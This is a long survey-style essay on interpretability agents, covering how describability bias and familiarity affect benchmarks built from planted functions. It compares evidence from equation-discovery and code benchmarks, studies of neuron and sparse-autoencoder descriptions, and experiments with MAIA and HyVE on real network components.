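LLM-SR recovered rearranged equations more often than the other equations but predicted their values less accurately, while LaSR recovered them less often but predicted their values more accurately. The two groups of problems also differ in subject, complexity and data, so these results cannot isolate the effect of familiarity. They also depend heavily on the scoring rule. In the most extreme case, LLM-SR with Llama-3.1-8B predicted accurately on 88 per cent of the materials science problems but recovered the equation in only 4 per cent. An interpretability agent could similarly predict a neuron's activations well but rarely match the reference description,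 so whether it seemed to struggle with unfamiliar functions would depend on which of the two a researcher scored.

The LLM-SRBench results probably apply only partly to network components. A model that reads the words "spring" and "displacement" can recall a law before looking at any data. A neuron has no such description, so recall may help less there. However, the models in LLM-SRBench work from fixed data, so if familiarity also helps an agent choose its experiments, the benchmark does not measure that benefit.

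### Altered laws of physics

In NewtonBench, a benchmark by Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2026), the agent chooses its own experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics, each built by altering a well-known law while keeping its units consistent. Under an altered law of gravity, for instance, the force might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each area has 27 tasks, one for every combination of three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system.

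This design makes it harder for an agent to recite a law, but a score on altered laws alone doesn't show how much familiarity helps. Measuring that requires testing the same agent on the original laws under the same conditions. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Its control scene is a simulated room with three movable balls and ordinary physics, and 14 other scenes each change one law. However, a single control scene is a weak basis for comparison, because some changes to a law may be easier to notice than others for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

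The altered laws may also be more familiar than they seem. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that interactive physics benchmarks barely test the conceptual part of discovery, because they typically present standard laws with shifted parameters and tell the agent which variables matter. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) uses NewtonBench as one of its tests and confirms that the agent there knows the relevant variables from the start.

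This limits what we can learn about interpretability from such tests. An agent that knows that force depends on two masses and a distance only has to find the formula. With a neuron, most of the work is often finding which property of the input matters. The agent has to discover, for example, that the neuron responds to vehicles rather than to nouns, short words or words about cities. An agent could be good at adjusting a familiar formula and still be poor at finding the relevant property.

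*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) moves further from textbook problems, with 118 problems drawn from ongoing research in six disciplines. Current models found some good laws, but not reliably, partly because agents did not consistently pick the best of their own candidates. Familiarity should help an agent think of the right hypothesis, but when agents picked poorly, they had already thought of a better one than they submitted.

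### The same function with and without its name

Changing an equation risks changing its difficulty too. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing only the function names the agent sees, not the functions themselves. The benchmark contains 1,114 hidden Python functions, taken from three public collections of programming exercises. In one version, the agent sees each function's real name, such as is_palindrome. In the other, every function is named "solution".

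The agent starts with ten input-output examples of a hidden function and has to write a program that computes the same function. It can choose more inputs until it has seen 30 examples, and it can submit a program for checking twice. The checker looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs, and the agent can use any such input to correct its program. This task is much closer to what an interpretability agent does than LLM-SRBench is.

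All 18 models solved fewer functions without the names. The average loss was 8.2 percentage points. The table shows half of the models, and its last column gives each model's loss as a share of its score with names.

| Model | With names | Without names | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% | 6.8 | 11% |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 47.7% | 5.5 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% | 8.5 | 17% |
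| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% | 5.2 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38.6% | 26.7% | 11.9 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% | 9.1 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 15.8% | 13.4 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.4% | 19.7% | 8.7 | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 4.8% | 6.2 | 56% |

Wei and colleagues call the drop modest and conclude that reasoning from examples matters more than the name. That conclusion fits the best models, which lost only about a tenth of their successes, better than it fits most of the others. Thirteen models lost between a fifth and a half, and the weakest, Llama-3.2-3B, lost more than half. Stronger models seem to depend less on the name, and the models of 2026 might depend on it even less, but these results stop at early 2025.

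Wei and colleagues also note that the ranking of the models barely changed, but two pairs did swap places. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than the much larger Llama-3.2-90B with names, as did Llama-3.1-405B compared with GPT-4o, and both orders reversed without names. The differences are small, but such reversals are to be expected when one agent relies on familiar answers more than another.

A name helped the two best models about as much as being allowed to see 20 more examples. Across both versions of the benchmark, raising the limit from 10 examples to 30 added 4.8 points to o3-mini's success rate and 6.8 points to o1-mini's. This fits the idea that an agent needs less evidence for a hypothesis it already finds probable. The comparison is rough because the models often stopped before reaching the limit. With a limit of 30, o3-mini looked at only about 16 examples on average.

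This experiment has an important limit as evidence about describability, because renaming a function "solution" hides the name without making the function harder to describe. Checking for palindromes is still a familiar task, and an agent that tries a few words may find the right description without the name. CodeARC therefore measures how much it helps to be given the right phrase. Describability bias concerns the difference between functions that have a good phrase to describe them and functions that don't, which could well be larger. The names may also have worked partly by helping a model recall a published exercise from its training data.

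Zettersten and Lupyan's colour experiments with people come closer to the right comparison, because they used colours that were easy or hard to name and gave participants no names. But sorting circles into two boxes is a much narrower task than describing a neuron, and because the researchers chose the inputs, the experiments cannot show whether names help with the search for inputs.

CodeARC also shows that a program can fit a handful of examples and still be wrong. Across both versions together, o3-mini's first program reproduced all ten starting examples for 67.6 per cent of the functions, but only 38.9 per cent of its first programs passed the checker. More than four in ten of the programs that matched all ten examples were therefore wrong. An interpretability agent that stops at the first description to fit its results could make the same mistake, and it may be especially likely to stop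 when that description is familiar.

### Prior knowledge when evidence is scarce

If familiarity works like a head start, it should help most when an agent has seen very little and matter less as evidence builds up. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found part of this pattern. They gave GPT-4o three kinds of hidden system:

- Programs that process lists of numbers, for example by picking out the third item.
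- Artificial languages whose strings follow a rule, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- An equation from economics that determines which of two baskets of goods a consumer prefers.

For comparison, Geng and colleagues ran Bayesian algorithms designed for each task, which update the probability of each candidate rule as evidence comes in. With only a few randomly chosen observations, GPT-4o did better than the Bayesian algorithms on programs and artificial languages, and Geng and colleagues suggest that it may have been drawing on prior knowledge. But GPT-4o's performance peaked at ten observations and then levelled off, while the Bayesian algorithms kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o had no early lead on the economics equation.

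Tests built from familiar functions are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent would use a hundred observations, because it can name a familiar function after a handful. It might need all hundred to identify an unfamiliar component, and this evidence suggests GPT-4o would make poor use of the extra ones.

Prior knowledge also caused some failures. Geng and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst failures on each task. In 17 of the 20 on programs, the model overcomplicated the problem, reading too much into the data and proposing an unnecessarily elaborate rule. They describe this as falsely assuming prior knowledge about the system. On the economics equation, the model usually failed in the opposite way, neglecting the data or drawing too generic a conclusion in 16 of 20 cases.

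GPT-4o did better on all three tasks when it chose its own queries. Better data was not the only reason, because GPT-4o did worse when Geng and colleagues gave it the same queries and answers as ready-made observations. In FIND, once GPT-4 had exemplars, experimenting did not improve its results on topics but improved them a good deal on relations. A researcher who supplies strongly activating inputs may therefore leave the agent little to work out about one kind of component but much to work out about another.

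Geng and colleagues did not compare familiar rules with unfamiliar ones, so their results don't isolate the effect of familiarity. They offer prior knowledge only as a tentative explanation for GPT-4o's early lead. The Bayesian algorithms also start with assumptions about which rules are likely, and different assumptions could have narrowed or removed that lead. Another language model graded the descriptions of programs and languages from 0 to 10, so some of GPT-4o's score may reflect how well its wording suited the judge.

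### Famous functions that agents still miss

Agents still fail on many well-known functions. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 96 hidden systems, including programs, logic circuits, ciphers and moving objects. An agent explores a system for 10 or 20 turns. On most of the tasks, it must then predict the system's output for new inputs, so a short description of the system gets no credit by itself.

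Yin and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored above 70 per cent on most of the systems labelled easy and around 40 per cent on most of the hard ones. The easy programs include bubble sort and the Fibonacci sequence, and the hard ones include heapsort and the sieve of Eratosthenes. All four are textbook algorithms with well-known names, so having a name does not separate the two groups. Bubble sort is probably more familiar than heapsort, but it is also simpler. They set the labels by combining a system's complexity with how difficult people found it, so their results cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of simplicity.

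Poor exploration explains many of the failures. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always becomes the same other letter, so a single query containing the whole alphabet would reveal the code. Leading models commonly used all their turns on ciphers to try one letter after another. On a system called "Zigzag Cipher", which Yin and colleagues labelled easy, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried single letters and short words such as "cat" and "book", then got every test question wrong. Zigzag ciphers normally rearrange the letters of a message, which a single letter cannot show.

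The models also made little use of what they learned from earlier queries. Yin and colleagues gave three strong models the answer to each query either immediately or only after the last query. All three performed about the same in both conditions, on circuits and on ciphers, though an agent that adapts should do better with immediate answers.

A familiar concept can help an agent move from one successful input to the next only if the agent chooses its queries based on earlier answers. GPT-4 plainly did this in FIND's road transport run. It may be easier to think of a good next step with everyday words than with circuits. If so, familiarity would help an agent's search most on functions like FIND's topics, and the agent could lose that help on a neuron that responds to something without an everyday name. Yin and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore better.

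## Can words state what real network components do?

Published estimates of the share of neurons that fit a short description range from under 1 per cent, for a language model in 2023, to 96 per cent, for a selected group of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex in 2026. Much of this range arises because researchers have described different units, allowed descriptions of different lengths and set different standards for a good one. The true share matters because an agent's score on planted functions is a poorer guide to its performance on real components when more of those components lack a short description.

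### Scoring a description without an answer key

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used predictive scoring to grade descriptions of all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In this method, GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, and the neuron's activation on each token, then writes a short description. Another copy of GPT-4 gets the description and some passages, but not the activations, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if the description is useless.

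Many neurons are inactive on nearly all text, so a few random passages may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored descriptions on both random passages and those that activated the neuron most strongly.

A good correlation does not show what the neuron contributes to the network's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class, explain that Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test. It overwrites the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how far the network's next-token predictions move:

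score = 1 − (change using predicted activations) / (change using the neuron's average activation).

A description scores 1 if the predicted activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

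The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and it was lower for neurons in deeper layers. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. A later count gives about 1,700, but both figures are less than 1 per cent of the neurons.

The best-described neurons were atypical. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports that most of the top thousand, with scores from 0.83 to 0.98, were in the first few layers. These layers are closest to the input, so their neurons probably depend more directly on which word is present. OpenAI describes most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting" and adds that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons.

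Atkinson and Feucht discuss a different description method, whose scores also fell in later layers of the language model BERT. They note that scores in Bills and colleagues' study dropped steeply when the model being described was larger. FIND's topic functions respond to single words, so they may resemble the neurons that are easiest to describe more than those deep inside a large model.

### Neurons that respond to several things

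OpenAI suggests two reasons why a neuron might have no short description. It could respond to one concept that people don't understand or have no word for, or it could be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A network that represents more concepts than it has neurons is likely to have polysemantic neurons, because some concepts have to share a neuron. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

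A simplified calculation shows how polysemantic neurons affect the score. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to k unrelated topics, all equally rare, and a description names m of them perfectly. On random text, the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about

√(m / k).

A description that names one of a neuron's two topics scores 0.71. Naming one of four scores 0.50, and naming one of ten scores 0.32. A description can therefore miss half of what a neuron does and still score above 0.7. It could score even higher on a mixture that includes the neuron's strongest activations, if those come from the topic it names.

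The same formula suggests that polysemantic neurons cannot fully explain the low scores. If they did, an average of 0.15 would require each description to name only one topic out of about 44. It seems more likely that many descriptions were wrong even about the part of the behaviour they covered, that GPT-4 made poor predictions from them, or that the neurons did something more complicated than respond to a list of topics.

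### Errors in the best descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the description.

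On average, only 64 per cent of the examples that fitted a description activated its neuron (precision), and only 50 per cent of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its description (recall). For instance, "Wednesday" activated a neuron described as responding to days of the week, but "Thursday" did not. Similarly, "1959" activated a neuron described as responding to four-digit years, but "2003" did not.

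Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could originally score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000" and "2001". The original scoring used five passages with strong activations and five random ones, so it would expose the mistake only if a random passage contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of exposing the mistake is about 0.5 per cent, so the description would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of its two examples.

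Their own test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as a response, so a description that covered only a neuron's strong responses scored lower. They also tested only descriptions that GPT-4 had written. A neuron that responds to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday" might have a good short description that GPT-4 missed.

Over 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons contain the words "related to", which makes them hard to test. For example, Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Two readers could make different predictions from the same description, so a component's measured describability depends partly on the person or model reading it.

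Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affect what the model does. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' activations with those recorded for the year 2000. If those neurons encoded the year, the model should have answered 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, although no single neuron changed an answer on any task.

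This is weaker evidence about whether words can describe neurons, because a neuron might respond only to years yet have little influence when hundreds of others do the same job. But the neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect than those chosen by their descriptions, so GPT-4's descriptions left out useful information.

### A weak describer or a poor test

Some of the low scores reflect the limits of GPT-4, an old model by 2026 standards. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote higher-scoring descriptions, and that scores also rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions. People also wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. EleutherAI, a research group, later built a similar system with newer models and found that the models' descriptions were similar to those people wrote.

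The choice of test inputs can also hide errors. In studies of vision models, human raters usually see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall. The description "animal" would pass for a neuron that responds only to lizards, because every lizard is an animal.

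Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept across a collection of images. Raters made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images, so if a concept appeared in 100 images out of 100,000, a single rater would correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark about 13,000 others. The researchers dealt with this by showing raters the most informative images more often and combining several ratings of each image using Bayes' rule. Together, these steps cut the cost from $108,000 to $720.

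In one comparison covering two vision models, the most accurate descriptions were weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". They were more accurate than the prose descriptions that recent methods generate with a language model. A weighted list works well for a neuron that responds most strongly to dogs and somewhat less to cats, so some neurons that seem hard to describe may only need a description that is longer or more exact than a phrase.

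### Describing directions instead of neurons

A neuron may also be the wrong thing to describe. If a network spreads each concept over many neurons, a particular combination of their activations, called a direction, could be easier to describe than any single neuron.

Bills and colleagues searched for directions of this kind. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to match those predictions more closely, and repeated the process. In the layer they tested, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5 per cent of neurons.

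This shows that describable directions exist, but not that they are typical or that the network uses them. The search selected each direction because a phrase fitted it, and a similar selection makes planted functions easy to describe.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without using a language model to select them. They learn to rebuild a network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features for each input. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept. There are far too many features to describe by hand. *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, would need tens of millions of descriptions, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

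*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 sparse autoencoders. For each feature, one language model wrote a description from strongly activating examples. Another model read the description and tried to rank three new examples by how strongly they activated the feature. One example activated it weakly, one moderately and one strongly.

The judge ranked all three examples correctly about 62 to 64 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. The descriptions were clearly useful, but a description that always identified the strongest example and revealed nothing about the other two would score 50 per cent. Descriptions often left much of a feature's behaviour unexplained, even when the feature came from a method meant to isolate single concepts.

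Zhang and Wang ranked features by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature supplies. The top quarter scored slightly lower than the rest, at 61.8 per cent compared with 64.1 per cent. The difference did not appear in two of the seven types of sparse autoencoder, but it persisted when they compared features that were active equally often. A similar pattern appeared in a separate experiment that used known concepts and no language-model judge. An average that counts every feature equally may therefore slightly overstate how describable the dominant features are.

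An accurate description of when a feature is active can still mislead readers about what the feature does. Zhang and Wang found one feature that responded to "the" and another that responded to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. Yet adding either one to the network's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way. A reader who saw only the descriptions would probably assume that the two features had different effects.

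### High scores in random networks

A good description score does not show that a feature is part of anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with randomized weights. The random models could not predict text, so their features had no learned function to describe.

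For each sparse autoencoder, Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features. The same model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage activated the feature. In the largest network, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. The gap was wider in smaller networks, where features from random versions scored lower.

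The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate. These features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Random weights still turn the same token into similar activations each time it appears, so a sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for that token. When Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to around chance.

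Features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those from the random networks stayed simple throughout. The average score did not reflect this difference. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned are probably less interested in features that just detect a token, so words could describe a much larger share of all features than of the features these researchers care about.

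### How neurons change in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran the same inputs through two models and matched a pair of neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by the correlation between their activations. They call these matches Rosetta Neurons.

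The number of Rosetta Neurons grew with the total number of neurons, N, roughly as

N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Because α is below 1, Rosetta Neurons make up a smaller share of all neurons as models grow. The language models in the study had between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. With α = 0.6, the number of Rosetta Neurons would grow about tenfold over that range, but their share would fall to about a fifth of what it was. Vision models showed a similar trend.

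The Rosetta Neurons also became more selective in larger models, responding more consistently to a single concept, while the other neurons remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as the result of concepts competing for a limited number of neurons. The most useful concepts get neurons that respond mostly to them, while less useful concepts share neurons. Each network mixes these concepts differently, so the shared neurons have no close match in other networks. As networks grow, they gain more single-concept neurons but even more mixed ones.

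If selective neurons are easier to describe, a larger network would contain more describable neurons, but they would make up a smaller share of its neurons. This would fit the steep drop in scores for GPT-4's neuron descriptions in larger models. But a selective neuron may be hard to describe, since it could respond very consistently to something that has no name. A neuron without a match in another model could also have a simple description.

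Untrained networks produced very few Rosetta Neurons, and the number of these neurons did not grow steadily with size. Matching neurons across models therefore separated trained networks from untrained ones, which the description scores in Heap and colleagues' study often did not do.

### Neurons in monkeys' visual cortex

The most favourable evidence comes from brains. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1 and V4. V1 handles early steps of vision, such as detecting edges, and V4 responds to more complex combinations of shape, colour and texture.

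Lad and colleagues tested their images on digital twins instead of live monkeys. These twins are neural networks trained on recordings from real neurons to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. The researchers first ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and took the 15 that activated each neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote a detailed caption for each of these photographs and then summarised what the captions had in common. For one V4 neuron, the summary described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

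To test a description, they used it to generate new images and rotated, resized and shifted each one to suit the neuron. A neuron passed if at least one image had a stronger predicted response than 95 per cent of natural images. They also described the 15 photographs that activated a neuron least and tested whether images made from that description could push the response into the bottom 5 per cent. This second test left out neurons that were nearly inactive most of the time.

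| Test | Neurons | Passed with described images | Passed with random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, strong response | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, strong response | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, weak response | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, weak response | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The random images went through the same rotation, resizing and shifting, so those adjustments cannot explain the high pass rates. 84.4 per cent of V4 neurons and 80.6 per cent of V1 neurons still passed under a stricter standard, the top 1 per cent of natural responses.

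These are shares of neurons, and they do not measure how much of each neuron's behaviour a description explains. The test checks whether images that fit a description can activate the neuron, but not what else might activate it. A neuron that responded to both eyes and brickwork would pass with a description that mentioned only eyes. The descriptions were also longer than a typical benchmark label, because Gemini had to cover shapes, colours, positions and sizes, as well as changes that would make no difference to the neuron.

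The choice of neurons may also raise the figures. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses the digital twins predicted well, which left 84 per cent of the recorded neurons in V1 but 52 per cent in V4. The V4 neurons that passed the strong-response test therefore make up about half of the recorded V4 neurons. The excluded neurons might have passed too, or the twins might have predicted them badly because those neurons do something more complicated.

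Lad and colleagues also warn that Gemini, the image generator and the V4 twin were trained on data that overlap heavily with the photographs used to find each neuron's preferences. The models may agree partly because of this overlap. It is not the whole explanation, because random images did much worse when tested with the same twins, but the results might be weaker for other types of image.

The two areas differ most in how well words describe what suppresses a neuron. Lad and colleagues suggest that V1 neurons depend on exact angles and spacings, which ordinary language rarely specifies, or that a V1 neuron may have many kinds of suppressing image that one description cannot cover. The image generator may also fail to draw what is described. Neuroscientists already describe many V1 neurons mathematically, using a striped pattern defined by a few numbers such as its angle and spacing. These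 neurons are describable if a short formula counts as a description, even when a phrase is too imprecise.

### How many components lack a short description?

No study gives a figure to replace the 40 per cent of components left unnamed in the invented example of agents A and B. Such a percentage is clear only when the maximum length and required accuracy of a description are specified, and the studies differ on both. GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons were short and had to predict activations token by token. Gemini's descriptions of monkey neurons were much fuller and had to produce only one strongly activating image.

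The answer can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and compared a correct description of each with one that swapped which examples activate it strongly and which moderately. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features on their ranking test, for 67 on a test that predicted activations on a ten-point scale, and for at most 22 on any test that only checked whether the feature was active. A researcher using a yes-or-no test could easily accept a description that is wrong about when a feature is most active.

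Failing to find a short description also doesn't prove that none exists. In 2023, descriptions of more than 99 per cent of GPT-2 neurons scored below 0.8, but better models, revised descriptions or weighted lists might explain many of these neurons. Lenient tests cause the opposite error by passing descriptions that miss much of what a component does. The published percentages therefore don't give reliable upper or lower limits on the share of components that can be described briefly.

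Some neurons probably can't be described accurately in a short phrase. Many neurons respond to several things, and weighted lists have outperformed prose descriptions of vision neurons. Sparse autoencoder features are probably easier to describe on the whole, partly because some of them only detect particular tokens.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than any single percentage, because the describer and the scoring rule stay the same. They suggest descriptions work best for neurons near a language model's input and for neurons in smaller models. Benchmarks made of single-word topics and tiny transformers most resemble these easier cases.

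## Does success on planted functions carry over to real components?

Success on planted functions carries over to real components in part. Few experiments have tested this, and none has measured how much accuracy an agent loses on real components. MAIA beat the same older method on both planted and real neurons. When Khan and colleagues moved their circuit agent from planted circuits to a real one, two of the language models powering it did well. A third, which had scored highest on planted descriptions, got seven of ten real components wrong.

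FIND's developers claim less for the benchmark than their laboratory did in a publicity article. *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, published by MIT CSAIL, where most of the developers worked, says that FIND compares methods in a setting that "translates to real-world performance". In the appendix to their paper, Schwettmann and colleagues say that FIND tests "necessary, but not sufficient" capabilities, and that the ultimate test of a method is whether it produces useful insights about real models, which FIND does not evaluate.

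Schwettmann and colleagues ran their agents only on planted functions, so no experiment supported the publicity claim. The more cautious claim is that FIND tests necessary abilities. If it does, an agent that fails on FIND should also struggle with real components, and the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of FIND's functions adequately. But nobody had tested that claim either. For example, an agent could fail to write code for a noisy sine wave and still recognise a neuron that responds to dogs.

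### MAIA on planted and real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, because MAIA used the same tools and procedure on synthetic and real neurons. For the real neurons, they picked 100 units at random from a range of layers in each of three vision models. ResNet-152 was trained to sort photographs into labelled classes, DINO was trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP's image encoder was trained to match images with text.

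MAIA was compared with MILAN and with human experts. MILAN is an earlier system that describes a neuron from the images that activate it most, without running any experiments. The experts wrote their own programs using MAIA's tools and described a random quarter of the neurons, about 75 real and 21 synthetic ones.

On the synthetic neurons, human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73 per cent of trials and to the experts' in 53 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83 per cent, so the results don't clearly show that MAIA was better than the experts.

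In predictive scoring, MAIA's descriptions of the real neurons scored higher than MILAN's in all three vision models and often about as high as the experts'. On the synthetic neurons, MAIA's descriptions also scored higher than MILAN's and as high as the experts' by the same method.

MAIA's advantage over MILAN therefore held on real neurons too, but its accuracy may have been lower there. The predictive score is an average activation. A synthetic neuron's activation is a detector's confidence, while a real neuron's is in whatever units its network uses, so the difference between a synthetic score and a real one is meaningless. MAIA, MILAN and the experts could all have done much worse on real neurons and still ranked in the same order.

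### Test images that start as sentences

The scoring method could also miss behaviour that its text prompts don't describe, a problem that matters more for real neurons. GPT-4 wrote 42 image prompts per neuron from the three competing descriptions, and every test image was generated from one of these prompts.

Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and also to a fine woven texture that has no common name. If all three descriptions mention only dogs, the prompts will ask for dogs or for neutral scenes. The texture will then appear in the test only by accident, so all three descriptions will look accurate.

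A description of a synthetic neuron can also miss part of what the neuron does, but some prompt could always reveal the missing part, because each synthetic neuron responds to a phrase or a pair of phrases. There is no such guarantee for a real neuron. The scoring is probably most complete for synthetic neurons and least complete for the real neurons that are hardest to describe, so a comparison would understate the difference between them.

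Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, their default image generator, sometimes didn't draw what the prompt requested, and MAIA's results improved when they replaced it with DALL-E 3. A poor result on a real neuron could therefore come from an inaccurate image rather than a wrong hypothesis. They also warn that MAIA still needs human supervision, because it sometimes favours evidence for its existing hypothesis or draws conclusions from too few images.

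### Choosing neurons without describing them

Another experiment by Rott Shaham and colleagues does not need a correct phrase. They trained a small image classifier on pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against a particular kind of background, so the classifier could do well by recognising the background instead of the dog. The test pictures paired the breeds with different backgrounds.

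The researchers had MAIA investigate which of the 50 most informative neurons in the classifier's last layer responded to a single breed regardless of background. MAIA kept 22, and the researchers trained a new classifier on the outputs of those neurons alone, using the original, misleading pictures.

| Neurons used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 in the layer | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
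| 22 of the 50, at random | 70.5% |
| 22 selected by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 selected by MAIA | 83.7% |

The statistical method reached 86.5 per cent with 22 neurons when it could use pictures with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA never saw.

This is good evidence that MAIA's experiments reveal something true about real neurons, since a vague or merely plausible description would not have raised the accuracy. But it comes from one small network, and the researchers told MAIA that the important distinction was between breed and background. MAIA had to sort neurons by a known property, which is easier than finding out what an arbitrary neuron responds to.

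### HyVE on planted circuits and on addition

Khan and colleagues ran their circuit agent, HyVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), with four language models on AgenticInterpBench's small planted circuits. They also ran it with three of those models on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model with 8 billion parameters.

The real circuit comes from an earlier study of mental arithmetic in language models and adds three numbers, as in "12+30+7=". Khan and colleagues selected ten components: five attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, three MLP blocks, and two later attention heads whose outputs seem to point towards the answer. They included four components that look important but make little difference when removed, to test whether HyVE would detect this.

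Three people rated each description of a real component as correct, partly correct or wrong, and the majority decided. The last row of the table shows those ratings on the scale used for planted descriptions, where a partly correct description earns half a point.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: tag accuracy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
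| Planted: description quality | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Planted: task accuracy | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Planted: share of code that ran | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Real: correct / partly / wrong | 8 / 2 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 7 | not tested |
| Real: description quality | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.20 | not tested |

Claude and GPT-5.4 described the real components better than the planted ones, the opposite of what describability bias predicts. A difference in grading explains some of this gap, because each planted description received the lower of two judges' grades. But even the more generous judge gave the planted descriptions only 0.68 for Claude and 0.58 for GPT-5.4.

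GPT-5.4's planted score may also understate how well it reasons. On a sample of planted components, human raters judged its plans for testing hypotheses to be the soundest of the four models', but only about half of its code ran without an error. Many failures came from mistakes unrelated to the planted functions, such as mishandling array dimensions or misusing a library function.

Gemini, by contrast, had the highest task accuracy on planted circuits and nearly tied with Claude on descriptions, but it described only one real component correctly. Khan and colleagues found that it often took a sign of the answer inside a component as proof that the component helped produce the answer. One such sign comes from the logit lens, a tool that shows which output a network would favour if its processing stopped at a given point. However, a component can carry the answer without affecting it.

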